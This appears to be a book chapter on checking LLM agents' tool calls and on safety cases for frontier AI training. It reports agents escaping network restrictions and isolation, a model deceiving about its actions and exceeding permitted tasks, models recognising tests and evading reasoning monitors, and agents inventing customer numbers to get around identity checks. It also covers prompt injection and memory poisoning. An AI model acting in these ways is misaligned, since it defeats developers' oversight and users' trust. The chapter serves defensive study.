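Doshi and colleagues derive rules for tool calls with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that looks for harm caused by interactions between parts, even when no part has failed. Their example is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. The appointment clashes with a meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues to explain why.

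The analysis starts with everyone the agent affects and what each of them values. The user values privacy, so one possible loss is the disclosure of private information. The colleagues value timely news, so another is a late notice. The team then looks for behaviour that could cause each loss and writes a requirement against it. These requirements lead to two precise rules:

- The details of an event are private to the people attending it, and so is anything derived from them. No email may contain information that is private from its recipient.
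- After every change to an event, the agent must immediately email each person attending.

The first rule limits where data may flow, and the second fixes an order of tool calls. Other order rules specify what must come first. For the refund agent, using W for "unless" as in the platoon's rule on changing lane, one such rule is

¬refund W identity_confirmed

or "no refund unless the program has already confirmed the customer's identity."

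A program can check the order of calls from a list of past calls. Data flow is harder to check because anything the model has read may influence what it writes. The crudest solution, forbidding emails once the agent has listed the calendar, makes this agent nearly useless. Doshi and colleagues suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email. They would block clearly unacceptable flows and let safe ones through automatically. They would ask the user only about doubtful cases, because people stop reading confirmation requests when they see too many.

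All of this requires labels on the data. If the medical appointment has no "private" label, the first rule cannot protect it. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents, makes such labels optional. Doshi and colleagues want to make them compulsory, including labels for whether information is confidential and whether its source is trustworthy.

The researchers checked a small model of the calendar agent with Alloy, a tool that explores every sequence of steps up to a chosen length. Alloy quickly found the leak when the model left out the rules. Once the rules were included, it found no violation, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify the participants. The researchers have not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a real agent.

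### A refund agent, clause by clause

A shop might give its refund agent this policy: "Refund only the customer who placed the order. Never refund more than the customer paid. A manager must approve any refund above $50. Be fair."

The first three sentences translate into a condition that the program evaluates before it runs `refund(order, amount)`:

owner(order) = logged_in_customer ∧ refunded(order) + amount ≤ paid(order) ∧ (amount ≤ 50 ∨ approved(order, amount))

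Ana has logged in, and her order 1182 was for $80 headphones. The model proposes `refund(1182, 45)` because one earpiece is scratched. The order is hers, $45 is less than she paid, and the amount needs no approval, so the program pays it. If the model had proposed `refund(1182, 80)`, the last part of the condition would have been false. The program would not have run the tool and would have returned the message "refunds above $50 need a manager's approval". The model could then have asked a manager.

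The model supplies only the order number and the amount. The program gets everything else from the login and the shop's database, including the customer's identity, because the model could supply a false one.

The instruction "be fair" does not correspond to anything in the database. Two honest managers could disagree about whether a customer who has returned ten items this year deserves another refund. The unfair act is also often refusing a refund, which a check on the refund tool cannot detect because the agent does not call the tool when it refuses.

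Hong and colleagues found four kinds of clause that are hard to translate into rules a program can check: those that govern tone, forbid making things up, prescribe the order of a conversation, or require common sense. A company can sometimes substitute a narrower rule. For example, a shop could replace a fairness requirement with a rule requiring a refund whenever the courier has recorded damage. A program can check this, but the rule covers only one kind of unfairness. For the remaining clauses, the company can use a second language model to judge the conversation, though that model will sometimes be wrong.

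### AgentSpec: rules checked at run time

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, provide a small language for rules that a program checks while the agent is running. The shop's limit could look like this:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `trigger Refund` | The agent is about to call the refund tool |
| `check amount_above_50 !manager_approved` | The amount is above $50 and no manager has approved it |
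| `enforce stop` | End the task |

Short Python functions evaluate each rule's conditions. Besides stopping, a rule can run a fixed action, return the problem to the model, or ask the user to confirm. Asking the user makes sense when an agent spends the user's own money, but not when a customer asks a refund agent for a refund, because the customer would be approving their own request.

The first test used an agent that writes and runs code, with 30 dangerous requests in each of 25 categories. The agent tried to run code in 422 of the 750 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79 percent. The figure rises to 91 percent if two categories are excluded because the agent's code turned out not to contain the intended flaw. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run as harmless, so about one alarm in six was unnecessary. In one category, the rules flagged only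 three of 25 programs.

In the second test, a simulated household robot carried out none of the dangerous instructions when it had rules, compared with up to 79 percent without them, depending on the type of hazard. The rules also reduced its success on safe tasks from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. In a third test, a driving program obeyed traffic law in every run of eight scenarios in which it had previously broken the law or got stuck. Checking the rules' conditions took less than 3 milliseconds, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for a typical run of the robot or the coding agent.

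Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the test sets' descriptions of the dangers, so the results don't show how well the rules would handle a danger that nobody had described. They also gave OpenAI's o1 model a tenth of the cases and had it write rules. Its rules caught 87 percent of the remaining risky programs. For the robot, the reported recall of its rules was 71 percent, so they missed nearly three in ten dangerous tasks. One rule banned all pouring, which also prevented the robot from watering plants.

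### VeriGuard: policy code proved before use

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, let a language model write the policy as a program and then try to prove that program correct. The work happens in several steps:

1. The user describes the policy in English. A model writes a Python function that allows or denies an action, and separately a list of logical conditions that the function must meet.
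2. A model looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them. If no user is available, it picks the most plausible reading.
3. A model writes tests, including unusual inputs such as negative numbers, and corrects the function until it passes.
4. Nagini, a program verifier for Python, tries to prove that the function meets the conditions. If the proof fails, the model revises the function or the conditions.

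For the shop's limit, one statement to prove would be

{amount > 0} policy {allowed → (amount ≤ 50 ∨ approved)}

which reads "if the amount is positive at the start, then the function allows the refund only if the amount is at most $50 or a manager has approved it."

The proof does not cover the values that the function receives, which in VeriGuard a language model fills in from the agent's conversation. If a customer writes "your manager already approved this", that model might set `approved` to true, and the function would allow the refund while still behaving as proved. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that users must also check whether the conditions match what they meant.

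Researchers tested VeriGuard with four models on a benchmark of four types of attack, including prompt injection and false entries in an agent's memory. Between 50 and 64 percent of attacks succeeded without a defence, and none succeeded with VeriGuard. A simpler defence, which asked a language model whether an action broke the policy, also stopped every attack. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack success rate had already reached zero before the researchers added the proof step, so this test shows no safety benefit from the proof.

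VeriGuard's advantage over the simpler defence was that agents completed more tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, they completed 85 percent of tasks under VeriGuard and 68 percent under the simpler defence. Part of this gain may come from how VeriGuard responds to a violation. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ending the task stopped every attack, but no tasks were completed. When VeriGuard blocked only the offending tool call, the agent completed 45 percent of tasks. Warning the agent and requesting a new plan raised this to 62 percent but let 12 percent of attacks through. Blocking the call and also requesting a new plan stopped the attacks, and the agent completed 63 percent of tasks.

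### Symbolic guardrails for a single domain

Hong and colleagues use the term "symbolic guardrails" for checks written in ordinary program code rather than judgements by another model. They examined the policies of three agents with narrow jobs: an airline's customer service agent, an in-car voice assistant and an assistant for medical records. Ordinary code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74 percent), and 88 of those needed only simple measures, such as checking the values in a tool call or showing a fixed confirmation message. The medical policy is weaker evidence than the other two because language models generated it for the study.

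The researchers then ran the agents with and without the checks on 50 airline tasks, 100 car tasks and 300 medical tasks. The table shows their results alongside those of the other two designs. "Unsafe" means a dangerous task carried out for AgentSpec, a successful attack for VeriGuard, and a task with at least one broken rule for the guardrails. Because these measures differ, the percentages can be compared within a row but not between designs.

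| Test | Unsafe, without checks | Unsafe, with checks | Tasks completed, without checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household robot | 0–79% | 0% | 59% | 54% |
| VeriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 0% | 42% | 63% |
| VeriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 0% | 57% | 67% |
| VeriGuard, GPT-4.1 | 64% | 0% | 43% | 57% |
| VeriGuard, Claude Sonnet 4 | 50% | 0% | 89% | 85% |
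| Guardrails, airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 0% | 36% | 48% |
| Guardrails, airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 0% | 68% | 70% |
| Guardrails, car, GPT-5 | 21% | 0% | 59% | 72% |
| Guardrails, medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 0% | 59% | 67% |

VeriGuard's completion rates come from agents under attack, so part of the improvement comes from recovering work that the attacks had disrupted. The guardrails were tested mostly with ordinary users, yet completion still rose in every test. The airline gains are small enough to be chance, but those for the car and the medical records are not. Hong and colleagues attribute the gains to the error messages. When a check blocks an action, the message identifies the broken rule, and the agent often finds a permitted way to do what the user wanted instead of finishing the task wrongly.

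In another 50 medical tasks, simulated users tried to trick the agent into breaking a rule. When the agent ran without checks, they succeeded in 62 percent of the tasks.

The zeros for the guardrails are guaranteed, because the researchers counted only violations that the checks detect and block. Some checks also have a weak point. The airline's cancellation tool normally takes only a ticket number. To confirm ownership, the researchers had the model also supply a customer number, which the check compares with the one on the ticket. A model could pass this check by looking up the ticket and copying the owner's number. Taking the number from the login, as the shop does with Ana, would prevent this.

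### Gaps and errors in the policy

Enforcing a policy does not prevent harm that the policy fails to cover. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must answer every email from a certain sender. The agent reads the email, leaks a password and sends the answer. It has still obeyed the rule, which covers only reading and answering. The shop's formula also has a gap, because a refund of −$20 satisfies every part of it and might charge the customer.

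Barke and Murali's remedy is to forbid everything the policy does not expressly permit. An agent that may only read and answer emails then cannot call a tool that sends passwords elsewhere, but it could still write a password into an answer, so the company would also need a rule on data flow. Listing every permitted action is practical for a refund agent with three tools, but much less so for a general assistant that can run any command on a computer. In Hong and colleagues' review, the five benchmarks that gave checkable rules for an agent's whole job were all for agents with narrow jobs.

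A program can also perfectly enforce a rule that is wrong. If the shop accepts returns within 30 days and the program counts from the day of the order, a customer whose parcel took five weeks to arrive can never return it. Language models add further errors when they translate rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports a benchmark in which only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Another of o1's traffic rules imposed a speed limit for fog and rain only in the fast lane.

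Defenders of explicit rules can argue that a wrong rule is easier to find and correct than a wrong tendency in a model. The rule fails the same way every time, a manager can read it, and correcting one line changes the agent's behaviour at once. This is a good reason to prefer rules, but somebody still has to notice when a rule fails a customer, such as one whose parcel is late.

### Harm from a series of permitted calls

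After Ana receives $45 for the scratched earpiece, she asks for another $35 because the case is dented. Both amounts are below $50 and together they equal the $80 she paid, so the program allows both calls, and Ana gets a full refund without a manager's approval. The shop can correct this by applying the $50 limit to the total for each order. A customer could then spread claims over several orders, so the shop would also need a limit per customer.

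A check therefore has to take past actions into account, and AgentSpec's conditions can do this because they have access to the agent's history. The result also depends on how that history is recorded. Barke and Murali describe an agent that reserves a file and passes it to a helper agent. A log could record the file's release before the helper starts or after it finishes. Only one of these versions satisfies the rule "nobody may reserve a file twice without releasing it", although the agents did the same thing in both. Engineers have to specify how the program writes its log as carefully as they specify the rule.

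Hong and colleagues found that only five of their 93 enforceable requirements needed rules about order or data flow, which is encouraging for companies that want cheap protection. But the researchers examined the airline and car policies sentence by sentence, so they may have missed harmful combinations that the policy writers never thought of.

### The cost of blocking on long tasks

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) found a much less favourable trade-off between safety and completed tasks. They ran 2,970 simulated conversations with airline and shop customers, using two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In one arrangement, the model called tools directly. In the other two, it first planned, proposed a tool call and then checked its own proposal, using either general guidance or the company's policy.

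In the best case, the checker intervened against 94 percent of non-compliant actions according to the paper's abstract, or in 94 percent of conversations according to its introduction. Yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both correctly and without breaking a rule. After a blocked call, GPT-OSS-20B completed the task in at most 21 percent of conversations, and in the shop the rate fell to almost zero. Checking also multiplied the text the models processed by 2.0 to 2.8, which is the "tax" in the title. Many violations came from agents inventing customer numbers to get around the identity check.

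Mistaken blocks affect long tasks most because small error rates compound, as they do over the 65 decisions in breast cancer care. If a checker blocks 2 percent of correct calls and the agent never recovers from a block, about 90 percent of tasks with five calls will get past the checker, but only about 55 percent of tasks with 30 calls will.

The experiment's design partly explains the result. The checker was the same small model that had proposed the call, so it was likely to share the same misunderstandings. If it rejected three proposals in a row, the program carried out the last one anyway to keep the conversation going. Sah and colleagues rightly counted any resulting violation as unsafe, but a system that eventually runs a rejected call does not enforce its policy. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* attributes the low figure to agents finding other unsafe routes, and stresses that the finding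 comes from this single study.

Hong and colleagues used a later version of the same airline benchmark and found that completion rose. Their checks were ordinary code, a blocked call stayed blocked, and their models were stronger. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes. Together, the studies suggest that blocking does little to reduce completion if the check is accurate, the error message is specific, and the model is good enough to act on the message. A company with a small, cheap model should measure its own completion rate before relying on this finding.

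### Agents as ordinary software

Barke and Murali argue that an agent is a program spread across instructions, tools, stored memories, plans and the code that connects them. Engineers can specify what its runs must look like, check the parts before release, monitor it in use and repair it after failures. The model's randomness does not prevent this in principle. Programmers already handle unpredictable switching between tasks, as in the Deep Space 1 executive, by restricting which steps can happen in any order. A well-built cancellation tool would have prevented the airline's mistake by refusing to cancel flown flights for anyone, including a human clerk.

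Barke and Murali describe the limits of the comparison. An agent may rewrite its own plans and memory, so the program that engineers checked may not be the one that runs. Some conditions, such as whether food is rotten, depend on a model's judgement, which can be wrong. One run can also produce several different logs, as with the reserved file.

Some practices at AI companies already resemble software maintenance. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how users of Anthropic's research agent complained that it missed information that was easy to find. The developers had to add detailed records of each run before they could tell whether the search terms, the choice of sources or a broken tool was responsible. When they released updates, they kept the old version running alongside the new one so that agents could finish tasks already under way.

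Ge and colleagues surveyed 355 papers and found that testing accounts for the largest share of the work and requirements for the smallest, although engineers usually derive their tests from requirements. Arora and colleagues cite an index of 30 deployed agents, 25 of which had no published results from internal safety tests.

The evidence for the $50 limit stays valid when the shop replaces the model, as with the safety trips on the X-62A. But the shop must measure completed tasks again. It must also reconsider every clause it left to the model's judgement, such as "be fair", because for those clauses the shop relies on the model itself and on its developer's decision that the model was fit for release.

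## Safety cases for general-purpose AI models

The morphine pump's safety case covered one stated use, but a general-purpose model has no fixed task. When a developer releases a language model, the developer doesn't know that a shop will use it to pay refunds. Other customers might use it to write software, summarise patients' records or look for weaknesses in a bank's network. Nobody can list all the model's functions and search each one for hazards, and most of its answers can't be checked against a single correct answer.

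Developers can still start from the worst kinds of harm. OpenAI's governance framework (May 2026) covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. For each, a developer can argue that the model is not capable of causing the harm, lacks the necessary access, or will not behave that way. A list of harms is shorter than a list of uses, but it leaves out any harm nobody has thought of.

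*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk. This is close to Waymo's main claim for its cars. Including development extends the idea to unfinished systems. Unlike a half-built morphine pump, which cannot hurt a patient, a half-trained agent can already act on other people's computers.

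### Claims, evidence and assumptions

Suppose a company wants to train an agent to answer difficult questions by searching a stored copy of the web. It plans to use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and a grading program rewards good results. The main claim of an invented safety case is that the training run will not damage anyone else's computers. Four narrower claims could support it:

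| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the agent cannot break into other organisations' systems | Specialists tried to make it do so on practice networks, and it failed | The tests brought out everything the agent can do |
| Access: the agent cannot reach the live internet | Attack teams tried to get out of the training environment and failed | They left no gap for the agent to find |
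| Behaviour: the agent does not try to get around its restrictions | It made no attempt in thousands of test tasks | It behaves in training as it does in tests |
| Response: staff will stop the agent before it does damage | In drills, staff halted the run in time | In a real incident, somebody knows that they should halt it |

If the capability claim is true, the claims about access, behaviour and response hardly matter for this hazard. But the capability claim may not hold for a more capable model. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra, released in autumn 2026, at the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. OpenAI therefore has to rely on the other three claims for cyberattacks.

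Behaviour is the hardest of these to establish by testing. Three million test tasks without a single violation would show, at 95 percent confidence, that the model misbehaves in fewer than one task in a million. If customers give it 10 million tasks a day, that still allows up to ten violations a day. The calculation also assumes that the test tasks are a random sample of real ones and that the model behaves the same way on both. OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra casts doubt on the second assumption. The AI blogger thezvi points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the model showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. A model that recognises tests may behave better in them than elsewhere.

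### The pause of September 2026

According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, OpenAI's safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption failed on 20 September 2026, during a training run in which an agent had to identify the writer of a blog post from biographical clues. When its search tool returned nothing useful, the agent found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot.

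The first assumption was therefore false, but the second held. The monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Yet the run continued for another two and a half hours. It should have stopped automatically, and when it didn't, staff were unsure whether it was supposed to stop. Neither of OpenAI's stated assumptions covers the step between detecting a problem and stopping the run.

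The behaviour claim would not have helped either, because the agent acted this way even though OpenAI said its grading already penalised such conduct correctly.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It added blocking controls at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access, and decided not to resume training that model. The company called the incident much less severe than some earlier ones. In July, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The September pause used the safety case properly, because a claim loses its support when an assumption behind it fails. But a safety case should also help people find faulty assumptions before a run begins, and this one did not.

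### OpenAI's review process

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out what the company thinks such a document should contain. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this type of training, not staff use or public release.

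IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that, under the guidelines, several senior managers review each safety case and any of them can veto the run. The managers in charge of the run are also accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically. This rule would not have ended the September run sooner, because a person acknowledged the alert within minutes. A rule that OpenAI described later would have ended it sooner, because that rule stops the job automatically as soon as monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

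That rule belongs to a broader process in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November. The company says that it has introduced safety cases and requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour (behaviour that matches its developers' intentions) throughout training. A model passes through three stages, and needs a safety review before it moves from one to the next:

| Stage | What the model can do | Main protections |
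|---|---|---|
| Research | Train and work in isolated environments | Isolation, monitoring |
| Staff use | Do real work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | Alignment, classifiers, monitoring |
| Release | Work for the public | Alignment, classifiers, investigation of misuse afterwards |

Before staff can use a model, OpenAI tests it for particular failures, such as evading security restrictions, and replays records of past programming work to see how the model behaves. OpenAI runs more tests before release, including tests by outsiders for the most capable models.

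The argument for safety changes across these stages. During research, it rests largely on limiting the model's access. OpenAI writes that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm at this stage. The model has far more access by the time of release, so the argument in the later stages has to rely more on its alignment and behaviour, and additional test results and monitoring records are used to justify that reliance.

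OpenAI has also built a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. A fast shutdown still depends on somebody giving the order promptly, and in September most of the delay came before anyone gave it.

Reviewers must judge whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access", but the document sets no tolerable level of risk. By contrast, IEC 61508 sets maximum failure rates, and a carmaker can compare its cars with human drivers. The decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal Safety Advisory Group, but this wording does not require it. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's 2025 rules for severe risks, the advisory group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject.

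The process can stop a release, as it did when OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, after internal tests. Rai (2026) explains in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and that it sometimes went beyond the task it had permission for. A claim about behaviour should rule out both faults.

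### David Robinson's criticism

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its major models, resigned in autumn 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI's Latest Safety Lead Exit*, he had worked there for about three and a half years, overseen the reports for 12 launches and helped draft the *Preparedness Framework*.

In an essay for *The Atlantic*, Robinson objected to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding its problems and then strengthening the safeguards. The practice allows some failures by design, and Robinson argued that these will grow more serious as models become more capable. He blamed a culture of confidence that problems can be solved as they arise. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his two proposals. AI companies should rely more on safety expertise from other fields, and before anyone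 builds significantly more capable systems, new science should ensure that models "make safe choices when we aren't looking".

OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage and secure, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training.

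The record partly supports each side. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, before any customer was affected. The September pause and the changes after the Hugging Face break-in fit Robinson's description better, because the company strengthened its controls after they had failed. Learning from failures is normal in engineering, and Waymo has repeatedly corrected its cars after incidents on the road. This method is reasonable when society can survive the worst failure and learn from it. Robinson objects that nobody has shown this to be true of much more capable models.

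### Who should review a safety case

OpenAI's guidelines give vetoes to the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, all of whom work for the company that wants to train the model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that the power to stop a run is not concentrated at one level of management. He doubts that a list of known risks can ever be complete, and wants developers to treat an attempted violation as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it. This is sensible because a blocked attempt is evidence against the behaviour claim, even though the access claim still holds.

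Outsiders have begun to examine some of the evidence. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI connects the assessments with its commitments under an accord with the White House. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the terms. Apollo will place six people in the company for four months to examine four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developers' intentions:

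- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during staff use.
- Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

Dividing a claim about behaviour this way is useful because each part needs a different kind of evidence. Someone can check the first claim by examining the training data, even if the model recognises every test. The fourth is already becoming harder to support, as OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests.

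The other assessments are narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, though it had proposed a broader survey. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of the alignment tests and will see documents from the safety cases. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would have the same access as employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four evaluating organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. In an NPR report reproduced in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, she said interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI answered that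 no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures. Such a check would have mattered more than another software test in the Tempe crash, because Uber filmed its operators but seldom watched the videos.

Government review remains voluntary in Britain. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute says it wants to help develop practices that could later become formal standards, but does not intend to impose requirements on developers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body by early 2027.

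Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed common capability limits that a company's models could exceed only after the company had demonstrated adequate safeguards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. The suggested measure is mainly perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published. A reviewer would need a better measure to know when a new safety case was due.

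### Layers of protection and the hierarchy of controls

OpenAI relies on several protections at once, so that if one fails, another may prevent the harm. Chemical plants have long worked this way, backing up an automatic shutdown with an alarm and a relief valve. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York applies this idea of layers of protection to general-purpose models.

The benefit depends on the layers being independent. If isolation fails to contain one escape attempt in 100 and monitoring misses one in 20, one attempt in 2,000 gets past both when they fail independently. But if a single fault, such as a wrongly configured server that both depend on, also disables both in one attempt out of 200, about one attempt in 180 gets through, 11 times as many. Improving the monitoring would hardly change that figure. A safety case with four layers therefore needs evidence about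 what the layers share as well as about each layer.

The York centre also uses the hierarchy of controls, which ranks safety measures by how dependable they usually are. Factory inspectors have used it for decades, and it translates to AI models roughly like this:

| Control | In a factory | For a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using the toxic chemical | Keep dangerous material out of the training data |
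| Substitution | Use a less toxic one | Use a less capable model for the job |
| Engineering controls | Enclose the machine | Cut the network connection, check tool calls in program code |
| Administrative controls | Train staff, put up signs | Write rules for users, have people approve actions |
| Protective equipment | Wear gloves | Help possible victims to protect themselves |

The measures at the top work without anyone's attention, while those lower down depend on people behaving well every day. Elimination removes an unusual amount of useful capability from a general-purpose model, because the same knowledge of viruses can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon. Developers therefore tend to choose measures from the lower rows, but under the hierarchy they must at least explain why they could not use a stronger one.

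The centre finds the word "guardrail" misleading, and the ranking supports this complaint. A guardrail on a mountain road is a steel barrier that stays in place whatever the driver does, and engineers measure its strength by crashing vehicles into it. AI developers use the word for a check in program code, a classifier that misses some dangerous requests, and a sentence asking the model to be careful. Only the code check is much like a barrier. Someone told that a model "has guardrails" cannot tell which of these it has or how often they fail.

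### Whether trained behaviour holds in new situations

A developer can test only a small part of the situations a general-purpose model will encounter, so a claim about its behaviour depends on how well training carries over to unfamiliar ones. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using older Claude models. After they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misconduct in a test built from fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero, even though giving advice is a very different task from facing the dilemma. Training on documents that explain how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AI systems that behave well, also helped.

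The researchers also trained on cases that closely resembled the test. Scores on that test improved, but separate audits of the model's behaviour showed no improvement. A reviewer who saw only the test scores would have concluded that the model had become safer. A safety case should therefore state how closely the training examples resembled the tests, and the people who write the most important tests should not share them with the people who train the model.

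The encouraging half of the result also has limits, because it comes from older models and one set of fictional dilemmas. Near-perfect conduct in those dilemmas is weak evidence of how an agent will behave during a programming task that lasts days. Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Explaining the reasons for good conduct may well be a better method than drilling examples, but neither source justifies assuming that a model will behave in use as it did in tests.

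### A proof in place of behavioural evidence

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to avoid that assumption. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a formal specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces either a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model, or an upper bound on the probability that it does not.

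For an electricity grid, for example, the world model consists of the equations for how current flows, with ranges for the weather and for demand. The specification might be that no line carries more than its rated current. An AI system proposes a schedule for the power stations, and the verifier accepts it only with a proof that every line stays within its limit for all weather and demand in those ranges. If there is no proof, the operators use a conventional schedule.

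The strongest argument for this approach is that the proof does not depend on the AI system's character. A harmful schedule would fail the check even if the system recognised tests or its good behaviour did not carry over from training. As in Anthropic's OSS-Verify project, a small program can check proofs written by an AI system that nobody fully understands. That project has also weakened the old objection that proofs take too much labour.

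The main objection is that no adequate world model exists for most of what a general-purpose model does, and no adequate definition of harm either. To prove that a chatbot's answer will not hurt a depressed reader, somebody would need equations for how that person will react, and a formula that separates harm from unwelcome but useful advice. A mistake in the world model also limits what the proof is worth. If the proof shows that the probability of harm is at most ε whenever the world model is right, and the model is wrong with probability δ, then

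P(harm) ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a billion and δ is one in a thousand, the total is still about one in a thousand. The verifier can reduce ε, but δ has to be estimated from observation and judgement. Krentsel and colleagues made a similar argument about the gap between a proof's assumptions and reality.

Defenders of the approach reply that a world model need not be exact or complete. It can be cautious, allowing more than could really happen, as the platoon researchers' model did when they removed the time limits from their vehicles. The proof holds as long as what really happens is among the possibilities the model allows. The specification can also rule out particular disasters without defining everything that people value. This is a good answer for the grid, where the physics is well understood and an overload is easy to define. For the chatbot, a world model cautious enough to include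 every possible reader would allow almost any answer to do harm, so the verifier would reject nearly all of them.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach, with Dalrymple as its first director. The programme looked for uses in bounded areas such as energy networks, telecommunications and clinical trials. A grid operator could use a general-purpose model without trusting it, because the proof would cover each schedule the model proposed. The proof would not cover medical advice the same model gave the operator's staff.
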